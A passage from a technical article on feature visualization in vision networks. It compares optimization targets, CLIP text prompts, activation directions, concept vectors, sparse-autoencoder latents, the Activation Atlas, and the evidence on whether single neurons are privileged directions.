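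The theory doesn't settle which target works better, though. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. It finds that sample quality improves significantly when the chosen class's logit gets more weight than the LogSumExp term. A possible reason, which it derives for mixtures of Gaussian distributions, is that the gradient of log p_k combines differences between class centers, whereas the gradient of the logit points directly to the center of the chosen class. Following the gradient of log p_k leads away from the other classes and can therefore miss the center of the chosen one.

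Tan (2024) compared all three targets directly in *DAM*. The classifier sorts three-dimensional point clouds, such as the outline of an airplane, into 40 classes. A diffusion model keeps the generated shapes realistic. Tan generated ten shapes per class.

| Target | Classified as intended | Variety score (minimum 1) | Distance from real shapes (FID) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.049 | 0.049 | 4.01 |
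| Probability | 99.7% | 1.134 | 0.011 | 4.83 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.781 | 0.009 | 5.68 |

FID measures how far the generated shapes are from real ones in the classifier's internal features. Tan concludes that the log-probability is clearly best. The logit shapes had more stray points, and the probability shapes were malformed. But the classifier assigned more than a third of the log-probability shapes to the wrong class. The variety score also accounts for about three quarters of the log-probability's lead over the probability in the combined score. It rises when the classifier's outputs differ between shapes, so misclassified shapes may increase it. The results support using log-probabilities for realism when there is a strong prior, but provide little evidence about photographs or about images made without a learned prior.

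### The limits of logits

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If the number is fixed, it doesn't change the images made by maximizing a logit either, since its gradient is zero. But suppose we add a number that depends on the input image x, such as t(x), ten times the average redness of x. The classifier's predictions stay the same, but the gradient of each logit becomes ∇z_k + ∇t, so the logit images for all the classes become redder. The images made by maximizing log p_k don't change, because t cancels out.

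*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this freedom to change the gradients of logits arbitrarily without changing the predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on heatmaps that show which parts of an image contribute to a class score. Altering the network strongly distorted the heatmaps based on logits but did not change those based on softmax outputs. Both papers study explanations of individual images, but class images depend on the same gradients.

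Even without deliberate tampering, the usual training loss, −log p_k for the correct class, doesn't determine t(x), because it depends only on probabilities. Part of what appears in a logit image may therefore have no effect on the classifier's decisions. One warning sign is a pattern that appears in the logit images of many unrelated classes.

A high logit also doesn't mean that the class has a high probability. With logits of 12, 14 and 0, the first class has a probability of only 0.12. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximizes "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Such an image shows what counts as evidence for a hartebeest, but log p_k is a better target for showing what distinguishes one from an impala.

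A class can also have a high probability when its logit is low. With logits of −5, −15 and −15, the first class has a probability of 0.9999. Zhu and Cangelosi chose logits for this reason. Their images for "ladybug" contain red and black spots in all four networks they tested, but the arrangement varies. MobileNet, a small convolutional network, produces clusters of repeated insects, while the vision transformer produces shapes without clear boundaries.

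Logits remain a standard choice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) says that logit gradients are more common in research on explanations, though it uses −log p_k to match its theory of training. Zhou and colleagues describe the target of earlier class visualizations as "label confidence", which could mean either the logit or the probability. Anyone who maximizes a logit can at least record the class's final probability and the highest-scoring other classes, which takes only one more pass through the network.

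### Text descriptions as targets

Some vision models have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, the best-known example, learns from pictures and their captions. One of its networks turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and another turns a text into a vector in the same space. The target can then be any phrase: maximize the cosine similarity between the embedding of the image and the embedding of the text. (The cosine depends only on the directions of the two vectors, a property that also matters for targets in hidden layers.)

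In CLIP, the cosine similarity between an image and a text takes the place of the logit. According to *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025), CLIP multiplies the cosine by a scale factor, and its training maximizes the log-probability of the right text for each image and of the right image for each text, within a batch of pairs. Ordinary logits can all shift by the same amount without changing the class probabilities. The second part of CLIP's loss restricts such shifts, because raising all of one image's similarities by the same amount would leave the probabilities of the texts unchanged but make that image more probable for every text.

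In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) applied this objective to many prompts. They started from noise at 64 × 64 pixels, enlarged the image to 128 × 128 and then 224 × 224, and varied it randomly at each step. The results can combine ideas that rarely occur together, for example by showing a panda as a mad scientist.

The objective has no term for other texts, so the image may match them too. The prompt "A beautiful landscape" repeatedly produced images that a safety filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Kazemi and colleagues compared the embeddings of the prompt and the finished image with those of 11,913 words, including many offensive ones. The words closest to the prompt included "scenic" and "peaceful", but several of those closest to the image were obscene. This is the hartebeest problem with many more possible rivals. A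 softmax over the prompt and a list of other texts would penalize such matches, but the image would then depend on which texts were on the list.

Maximization can also exaggerate a small preference. A second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 images optimized for the prompt "A successful student in university" as showing a man. When the prompt named a gender, more than 99% of the images matched it. Kazemi and colleagues interpret the first result as gender bias in the model. The result does suggest a preference, but it doesn't show how large the preference is, because nearly every run may end with a man even if images of men score only slightly higher than images of women.

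A high similarity doesn't guarantee a recognizable picture either. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) notes that both natural images and noise-like patterns can match a given embedding. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), text targets gave mainly noise with ordinary CLIP models and clearly recognizable features with models trained to resist adversarial changes. Matching the embedding of a photograph gave more realistic images than matching that of a text. The suspected cause is the "modality gap", the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the shared space. An image optimized to match a text embedding may end up with an embedding that no ordinary photograph has. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) addresses a similar problem in optimizing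 an image embedding instead of pixels. It penalizes distance from the average embedding of a large set of real images, scaled by how much those embeddings vary in each direction.

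## Maximizing a direction in activation space

A text prompt defines a target vector in CLIP's embedding space, and a researcher can also choose a target vector v for a hidden layer, with one weight per channel. We write h(x), or h, for the layer's activation vector at one position when the input is the image x. The program searches for an image that makes h match v. A single channel is the special case in which v is 1 for that channel and 0 for the rest.

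Other vectors are worth targeting because a network rarely uses its neurons in isolation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong et al., 2019) compares neurons to letters. The alphabet is enough to write English, but seeing how letters combine into words gives a much better idea of what the language can express.

### Size and alignment

Three objectives are common. The dot product is h · v. The cosine similarity is cos θ = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine-weighted dot product multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine:

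(h · v) · cosᵖ θ = (h · v)^(p+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^p

The next table compares them for a layer with two channels and v = (1, 0).

| Activation h | Dot product | Cosine | Weighted, p = 1 | Weighted, p = 2 | Weighted, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (−3, 0) | −3 | −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The dot product is higher for (3, 4) than for (2, 0), although most of (3, 4) lies in the other channel. The cosine is higher for (2, 0), but it gives (0.01, 0) the same perfect score. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, avoid using the cosine alone because an image could satisfy it while hardly activating the features. The weighted version with p = 2 gives (2, 0) a score of 2, (3, 4) a score of 1.08 and (0.01, 0) a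 score close to zero.

A higher p penalizes activations more for pointing away from v. An activation at 45° to v must be 1.4 times as long as one that points exactly along v to get the same score with the dot product, and 5.7 times as long with p = 4.

The gradients show how this affects the image. The gradient of the dot product with respect to h is v itself, so at h = (3, 4) it is (1, 0), and the second channel is free to take any value. If v has length 1, the gradient of the weighted objective is

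(p + 1) cosᵖ θ · v − p cosᵖ⁺¹ θ · h/‖h‖

At h = (3, 4) with p = 2, the gradient is about (0.82, −0.35), so the optimization raises the first channel and lowers the second. Even if v is a single channel, adding the cosine makes the optimization favor inputs that excite that channel without exciting the others, rather than any input that excites it.

The gradient of the cosine with respect to h has length sin θ / ‖h‖. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024) points out that the gradient approaches zero when a vector is very long or when the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. It also proves that optimizing the cosine makes the vectors grow, because each step is perpendicular to the vector it changes. This result doesn't guarantee large activations in feature visualization, because the program changes pixels and can't move h freely.

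The weighted objective has two further problems. With an odd p, the opposite direction gets a high score, as (−3, 0) does with p = 1. When h is nearly perpendicular to v, as it may well be for a noise image, the gradient is tiny because it scales with a power of the cosine. For example, 0.05 raised to the fourth power is about 0.000006.

*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that uses Lucid to reproduce the images of Carter and colleagues, solves both problems by replacing any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1. Below that value, the objective is the dot product times a constant (0.0001 for the notebook's power of 4). The gradient therefore points towards v from the start, and an activation opposite to v gets a negative score whether p is odd or even.

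The notebook computes its "cosine" by averaging over the 512 channels of mixed4c instead of summing, and it doesn't divide by the length of the target vector v. The result is cos θ · ‖v‖/512 rather than cos θ. If the target's length is below about 51, this value can never exceed 0.1, so the cosine weighting has no effect and the program maximizes only the dot product. Whether this happens depends on the scale of the layer's activations, which anyone reusing the code should check.

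Other libraries use different settings. Xplique's *Feature Visualization* page gives a default power of 2, and Hamblin and colleagues use 4. In *lucent*, a modified copy of the Lucent library, liv0617 switched the objective for a single position to the dot product and describes this as closer to Lucid.

### One position or all of them

Lucent has two direction objectives. One applies to a whole layer and, like the channel objective, tends to repeat the pattern. The other applies to a single position.

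When a direction involves several channels, the average dot product over a whole layer can't distinguish an image that shows two patterns side by side from one that combines them in one place. For example, suppose v = (1, 1)/√2 and a layer has two positions. If their activations are (4, 0) and (0, 4), each has a dot product of 2.83 with v, so the average is 2.83. The average is also 2.83 if both positions have the activation (2, 2).

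The cosine-weighted version can distinguish separate patterns from combined ones if the program scores each position before averaging. With p = 2, the separate patterns score 1.41 and the combined ones 2.83. Averaging the activation vectors first would lose this distinction. Maximizing the direction at a single position is the simplest way to find out what a particular combination of channels represents.

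### Correcting for correlated channels

Channels often respond to the same things, which makes it harder to choose v. Suppose channel 1 responds to fur, and channel 2 responds equally to fur and grass, so that h = (fur, fur + grass). Fur by itself produces the pattern (1, 1), but maximizing in that direction also rewards grass, because h · (1, 1) = 2 · fur + grass. The direction (1, 0) rewards only fur, because h · (1, 0) = fur.

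Carter and colleagues found that "whitening" the activation space, which removes its correlations, can improve the images, though they didn't fully understand why. To whiten, the notebook computes a matrix C of the average product of every pair of channels over the sampled activations, then replaces the target v with C⁻¹v.

In the example, if fur and grass are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1, then

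C = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], C⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] and C⁻¹(1, 1) = (1, 0).

The correction turns the pattern that fur produces into the weights that detect fur. This may be why whitening helps, at least with the dot product, since the optimizer can no longer increase the objective by adding something that only activates some of the same channels as the target.

Combining whitening with the cosine is more complicated. The cosine with the whitened target (1, 0) is highest when channel 2 is zero, which requires fur = 1 and grass = −1, meaning less grass than average. The cosine with the original pattern (1, 1) is highest for fur alone. The notebook uses the whitened target but divides by the unwhitened length of h, so if its cosine term takes effect at all, it may also suppress related features.

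### Random vectors and matrix factorization

A layer with 512 channels has infinitely many directions, so nobody can look at them all. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) describes a practical solution of choosing a basis (a set of axes that spans the space) and visualizing each basis vector separately. The channels are one of many possible bases.

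The simplest alternative is to draw v at random. If each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, about half the weights are negative. Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so the activation vector that best matches v has zeros in those places, and its cosine similarity with v is only about 0.71. Using activations from before the ReLU avoids this limit. Random directions are useful mainly as a control for directions that come from data. Researchers disagree about whether single channels are any easier to interpret than random directions.

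Matrix factorization finds directions in the activations. It approximates a matrix of activations, with one row per position and one column per channel, as the product of two smaller matrices. Each row of the second matrix is a direction, and the first matrix gives the amount of each direction at each position. If the method allows only non-negative numbers, the directions are combinations that a layer can produce after a ReLU. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses matrix factorization to divide the activations for a photograph into a few groups and make one image for each.

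### Concept activation vectors

A researcher can find the direction for a concept, such as "horse", by training a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for photographs with horses from those for photographs without them. The classifier's weights are the *concept activation vector*, or CAV.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested whether such vectors represent the intended concept. They used a late layer of ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For each kind they did the following:

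1. Train a classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Apply this classifier to more images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second classifier with these 50 mistakes as the positive examples.
4. Test both classifiers on 100 new images with the object and 100 without.

The ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time on average, and the second group, which had never seen the object, was right 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The average cosine between the two vectors for the same object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy comes from things that tend to accompany the object.

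An image that maximizes the "horse" vector may therefore show a horse's usual surroundings, even if the classifier is accurate, so the image is a useful test of what the classifier has learned. People who train a classifier for a concept tend to assume that it has learned the concept, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that they rarely use feature visualization to check. In their comparison of several kinds of classifier, which included such images, those that don't depend on where the object appears in the image did better.

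Another source of error would remain even with perfect training images. *Navigating Neural Space* shows that a classifier's weights can differ from the concept's direction because they also compensate for unrelated signals, called distractors. In the fur and grass example, the best classifier for fur has the weights (1, 0), while fur changes the activations along (1, 1). In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn two directions for each concept: an encoding direction, along which the concept changes the activations, and a decoding direction, used to read the concept from them.

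The dot product suits decoding directions, such as a classifier's weights, because it measures how much of the concept is present. The cosine-weighted objective suits encoding directions because it pulls the whole activation towards v. A simple encoding direction is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it, although this difference also includes anything that usually accompanies the concept.

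### Sparse-autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Bozoukov applied to InceptionV1, find directions without labels. The encoder turns a layer's activations into a set of numbers called latents, and the decoder reconstructs the activations from them. A typical encoder computes latent j as

z_j = max(0, w_j · h + b_j)

where w_j is a vector of weights and b_j is a bias. The target is therefore not purely linear in h. The bias doesn't change which image is best, and maximizing w_j · h + b_j, the value before the threshold, avoids the zero gradient of an inactive latent. This is the dot product objective again, with w_j as the direction. Some encoders keep only the k largest latents, so a latent's final value depends on the others as well. The decoder has its own vector for each latent, which gives the pattern that the latent adds to the reconstruction. It is an encoding direction,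 and maximizing it may produce a different image from w_j.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) maximized the latents of an autoencoder trained on the final average pooling layer of ResNet-18. This autoencoder is linear and its latents can be negative, so the threshold isn't a problem. But the sign of a latent is arbitrary, and if a latent is strongly negative for a class, you would have to minimize it to show what the class has in common. The pooling layer averages over positions, so the autoencoder's weights apply to the whole image.

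The image for a "golf ball" latent started as noise, then developed circular shapes and later the dimpled texture of golf balls. This is weak evidence that the autoencoder revealed anything new, because Flovik had fine-tuned the network on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that includes golf balls. The latent responds mostly to that class, so maximizing the class logit might well give a similar picture.

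Flovik's other experiments better show whether the network uses these directions. He changed the weights of the final layer to suppress the dominant latent for "church", which reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected other classes. Another latent responded to towers in photographs of both churches and old petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected. Optimizing an image for a shared latent like this would test the method better, since the latent doesn't correspond to any single class score.

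### Weights fitted to brain recordings

Directions can also come from outside the network. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) wanted images that excite chosen parts of the human brain. They used fMRI recordings of six people who had watched two hours of short film clips. fMRI measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, and the recordings divide the brain into *voxels*, blocks a few millimetres across.

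Shinkle and Lescroart ran the film frames through InceptionV3 and collected activations from 21 layers, from the first convolution to the class scores. They reduced each layer's resolution to leave at most about 5,000 numbers per layer, around 78,000 in total. They then predicted each voxel's response from these numbers using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. The fitted weights β for a voxel are a direction in the combined space of all 21 layers. Unlike the vectors above, β has separate weights for different positions, so it can represent a preference for part of the visual field.

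Many voxels respond to similar things, such as high contrast, so they didn't maximize the predicted response h · β directly. They rescaled each voxel's weights to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, subtracted the average weights over all cortical voxels, and scaled the difference to length 1. They then maximized its dot product with the activations. The images therefore show what distinguishes a voxel from the rest of the cortex and may leave out things that excite it strongly but excite other voxels too.

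For V2, an early visual area, the images contained patches of high contrast in the expected part of the visual field. Images for face-selective voxels contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective voxels contained what looked like buildings and streets. For one place in the brain where no body-selective area was known, the images looked like upright bodies, a result Shinkle and Lescroart treat as preliminary.

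They then tested the method with new brain scans. They combined the weights for each of five brain regions, made images for each region, and showed them to people in the scanner. In both people they report on, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and one region for the other. They also made images from the combined data of four people and showed these to four others. Four regions again responded more to their own images, and the difference was significant in three: V3 (another early visual area), a body-selective area and a face-selective area.

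This evidence is unusually direct because the responses were measured in a brain that was not used in the optimization. It supports the fitted directions for whole regions, but the images for single voxels, including the possible new body-selective voxels, have not yet been tested this way.

### The Activation Atlas

Carter and colleagues took their directions from the network's responses to photographs and arranged them on a map. For InceptionV1, they made each atlas as follows:

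1. Run one million random ImageNet training images through the network. For each image, keep the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges.
2. Use UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors near each other, to lay out the million vectors on a plane.
3. Divide the plane into a grid, and average the original activation vectors in each cell.
4. Use the average as v, and optimize a small image, called an icon, with the cosine-weighted objective and whitening.
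5. Label the icon with the class that these activations support most.

A cell's label comes from taking the dot product of each activation vector with the gradient of each class's logit with respect to that vector, h · ∇_h S_c, and averaging the results within the cell. The dot product estimates how much the vector contributes to the class. These estimates are fairly arbitrary in early layers, where a texture without its surroundings is weak evidence for any class.

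The notebook makes a smaller version, with 100,000 vectors from mixed4c and a 20 × 20 grid. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were enough in many cases. The notebook leaves out cells with ten or fewer vectors and optimizes each 80-pixel icon at the central position for 512 steps.

Averaging can create a direction that no photograph produced, such as (2, 2) from a cell that contains only (4, 0) and (0, 4). Larger cells make this more likely, and Carter and colleagues warn that a poor choice of grid can hide important features. They also tried grouping the vectors with k-means and two other clustering methods, but the resulting images looked worse to them and were harder to interpret.

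The atlas of mixed4c has recognizable regions. Below a region of animal heads are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then beaches, and then water, where the labels include "starfish" and "sea lion" even though no animals are visible. Other regions contain lettering, people, and round fruit sorted mostly by color. Some paths across the map follow a visible property, such as the number of people or the blurriness of plants. But UMAP determines the layout, so a smooth path on the map may not be smooth in the 512-dimensional space.

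Comparing layers shows how features combine. In mixed4c, sand and water appear separately and both support the class "sandbar", while mixed5b has icons that show both together. In mixed4d, the activations that support "fireboat" fall mainly into groups for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". But the atlases have no common layout, so similar features appear in unrelated places in different layers, and it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two similar networks.

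The most useful results came from comparing two classes. Carter and colleagues arranged icons by how much more they supported one class than the other. Between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", an icon of something round, shiny and metallic supported "scuba diver", although its top label was "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive features to recognize air tanks. An icon that supported "great white shark" over "grey whale" had "baseball" as its top label, probably because a baseball's red stitching looks like teeth and the pink inside of a shark's mouth.

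They used these observations to make predictions and tested them. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles to a frying pan to change the classification to "wok" worked less well. They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches produced the intended class in about 40% of cases, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tested patches of random noise as a control, to check that the effect didn't come merely from covering part of the object.

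The tests covered one network and a few selected comparisons, and Carter and colleagues say that many other pairs of classes and icons don't yield such patches. Patches made by direct optimization fool a network much more reliably. But a person chose the patches in these tests after looking at the icons, so their success shows that images of directions can help people correctly predict the network's mistakes.

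## Whether single neurons are better targets than other directions

Most feature visualizations target single channels, although a channel is only one of infinitely many directions in a layer's activation space. Papers that compare channels with other directions usually call the channels "neurons". Neurons might be better targets because the network's architecture treats their axes differently from other directions, or because each axis has one clear meaning. The architecture can treat an axis differently even if that axis has no clear meaning, so each claim needs its own evidence.

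### What a rotation changes

We can test exactly whether the neuron axes are special by rotating a layer's activation space, rotating the next layer's weights to compensate, and checking whether the network's output changes.

Suppose that a layer computes u = Wx + b from its input x, and the next layer multiplies u by its own weights V. A rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which turns all vectors together and keeps their lengths and angles. Replace W with QW, b with Qb and V with VQᵀ. The next layer then computes

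VQᵀ · Q(Wx + b) = V(Wx + b)

which is the same result as before. If the layer is purely linear, nothing in the network's output can reveal which axes were the original ones. Plain gradient descent from random weights also has no reason to put a feature on an axis rather than between two axes. (An optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, may still favour the axes.)

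Word embeddings represent words as vectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) note in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that these vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. Directions in the embedding space still have meaning. In an example that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". This arithmetic works equally well after any rotation.

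A ReLU between the two layers breaks the symmetry. For example, the ReLU turns the values (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by 45° first gives (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The next layer then receives −1 instead of 0. The only rotations or reflections that never cause such a change are reorderings of the axes, because any other Q sends at least one axis to a vector with a negative entry, which the ReLU sets to zero.

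A *privileged basis* is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. A layer has a privileged basis if it applies an elementwise ReLU, but not if it is purely linear.

The result depends on where the rotation happens. If it comes after the ReLU, replacing the next layer's weights V with VQᵀ undoes it exactly, because VQᵀ · Qa = Va for any activation vector a. The ReLU therefore makes the neuron axes different from other directions while the layer computes its activations, but the next layer can use any direction in those activations equally well.

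A privileged basis can encourage features to align with neurons during training, since a feature on its own axis can be switched off without affecting the others, but it doesn't guarantee this alignment. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, suggest which neurons should have clear meanings. With three neurons, the signs of the pre-ReLU values divide the space into eight regions. The ReLU leaves one region unchanged and reduces another to zero. In three of the others, only one neuron remains active and has to represent everything by itself. They therefore predicted that neurons that are often active alone would be easier to interpret. In the layer they studied, neurons whose responses followed the average of the whole population scored lower on their measure of interpretability, which fits the prediction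 but is only a correlation.

### Neurons against random directions

If training aligns features with the axes, neurons should be easier to interpret than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. They collected the held-out images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with either a single neuron's axis or a random vector. In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. One random direction, for example, appeared to respond to a loop at the lower left of a digit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space and not in the individual neurons.

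This is weak evidence that single neurons and other directions are equally good targets. Szegedy and colleagues judged a few rows of images by eye, without counts or raters blind to which rows came from neurons. Several of the digit rows also consist almost entirely of one digit. Images of the same digit tend to have similar activations, so the top few images for almost any direction may look alike.

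*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. The article gives no figures for either rate. Its authors hand-picked the random directions it illustrates for being interpretable, so the pictures can't show how common it is for random directions to look meaningful, only that some do.

The best evidence comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), who counted matches with labelled concepts in *Network Dissection*. They used a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene, and studied the 256 units of its last convolutional layer. Their image collection has labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They scored each unit as follows:

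1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above this level.
3. For each of 1,197 concepts, divide the overlap between the marked area and the labelled area by their union, adding up both over all the images.
4. Count the unit as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the result is above 0.04.

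The layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. The threshold for detection is lenient. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of eight pixels is enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

They then applied a random rotation Q to the layer's activations and scored the 256 new axes the same way. The number of different concepts fell by 80%. They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers Q^α with α from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and the count fell as the rotation grew. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated network classifies every image exactly as before. Its accuracy therefore can't explain why the original axes match so many concepts. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting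 Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop for both rotated networks.

The 80% drop is in the number of distinct concepts detected, not in the number of meaningful units. If ten rotated units all respond to sky, they add only one concept to the count. A unit that responds to something without a label adds nothing, before or after the rotation. The automatic labels are also imperfect. Among the units in this layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. But these problems affect the original and rotated axes alike, so they are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

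Bau and colleagues' result is strong evidence that training had aligned many features with the axes of this layer. It doesn't show that neurons are the best directions, because random directions are easy to beat. In a layer with 256 units, a random direction of length 1 mixes all of them, with typical weights of about 0.06. A direction that combines three or four related neurons might be clearer than any of them alone, and a random rotation would almost never produce it.

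### Units with several meanings

Some neurons, usually called "polysemantic", respond to things that appear unrelated. In *Feature Visualization*, unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, apparently not because of any feature that cats and cars share.

*Superposition* is the leading explanation. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal classifier in which each neuron responds to only one visual feature, such as the color red. But a network may benefit from representing more features than it has neurons. It can do so by giving the features overlapping directions, as long as few of them are present at once.

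Here is a small example with three features and two channels, h₁ and h₂. A cat activates only the first channel, a fox only the second, and a car both. The next layer can tell them apart with these three units:

cat = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), fox = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), car = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

| Image | h₁ | h₂ | Cat unit | Fox unit | Car unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fox | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
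| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and fox together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faint car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first channel responds to both cats and cars, yet the next layer correctly identifies a cat, a fox or a car when it appears alone. A cat next to a fox looks like a car, but this interference does little harm if cats and foxes rarely appear together. The negative weights on h₂ in the cat unit and on h₁ in the fox unit keep a car from activating either unit. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, discuss this as a general role for negative weights, which may cancel the excitation that overlapping features cause.

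The first channel is a poor target because a cat and a car both give it a value of 1, so its optimized image could show either or a blend. The direction (1, −1) is better, since it gives the cat 1 and the car 0. No direction isolates the car equally well. For example, the dot product with (1, 1) is 2 for the car but still 1 for a cat or a fox alone. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the general point that when features outnumber dimensions, some feature directions must also respond to several things. Replacing neurons with other directions can therefore reduce the mixing without removing it.

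A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two. Suppose a linear layer has two neurons and represents only two features, along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than dimensions, and a 45° rotation would give each feature its own axis. A neuron that responds to several features therefore shows that its axis isn't aligned with a single feature, but not how many features the layer represents.

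### Neurons against learned directions

Random directions are a weak baseline, so later studies looked for directions in the activations. Klindt and colleagues used an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small photographs in ten classes. They grouped the layer's activation vectors into 256 clusters with k-means and compared the cluster centers with the layer's 256 neurons. For each direction, they took the five photographs with the highest activation and measured how similar they looked, using a metric based on another neural network.

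Klindt and colleagues first checked whether such a measure agrees with people. In earlier experiments with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, people saw photographs that strongly activate a neuron, then chose which of two new photographs would also do so. The automatic measure predicted their choices with an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of up to 0.71 in early layers. Agreement was poorer in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues confined their main analysis to an early one.

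The cluster directions scored highest, followed by directions from a sparse autoencoder and then the neurons. The cluster directions still scored higher than the neurons when the task used photographs with moderate activations instead of extreme ones. Directions between two cluster centers scored much lower than the centers, so the centers were not just examples from a large region of equally clear directions. However, the units of the scale are arbitrary, so the scores don't show how much easier the directions would be for a person to understand.

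Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison on an untrained network and found that clusters beat neurons there too. Photographs in the same cluster produce similar activations, and even random filters respond similarly to photographs of similar color. Part of the clusters' advantage therefore comes from grouping similar photographs, not from anything the network has learned. Training did change the kind of similarity, since color best predicted the untrained network's responses and class labels became more useful for prediction after training.

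In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) compared learned directions with neurons whose function was already well understood. Each curve detector in mixed3b responds to curves in a particular orientation, but the known neurons leave gaps between the orientations they cover. Most of these neurons are in the module's 5×5 branch, so Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on that branch, with eight times as many latents as channels. She tested the latents on synthetic curves of various orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron covered.

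This is better evidence than a set of similar-looking photographs, because orientation can be measured and the gaps were known in advance. It also shows that someone who visualized every neuron in mixed3b individually would wrongly conclude that the layer has no detector for certain curves, although a combination of neurons detects them.

Gorton also examined unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and a third for both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active latents. The maximum activation of the latent for both orientations fell, while those of the single-orientation latents rose. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two separate features. Gorton presents her results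 as examples, not as a systematic test, so they don't show how many neurons would split as neatly.

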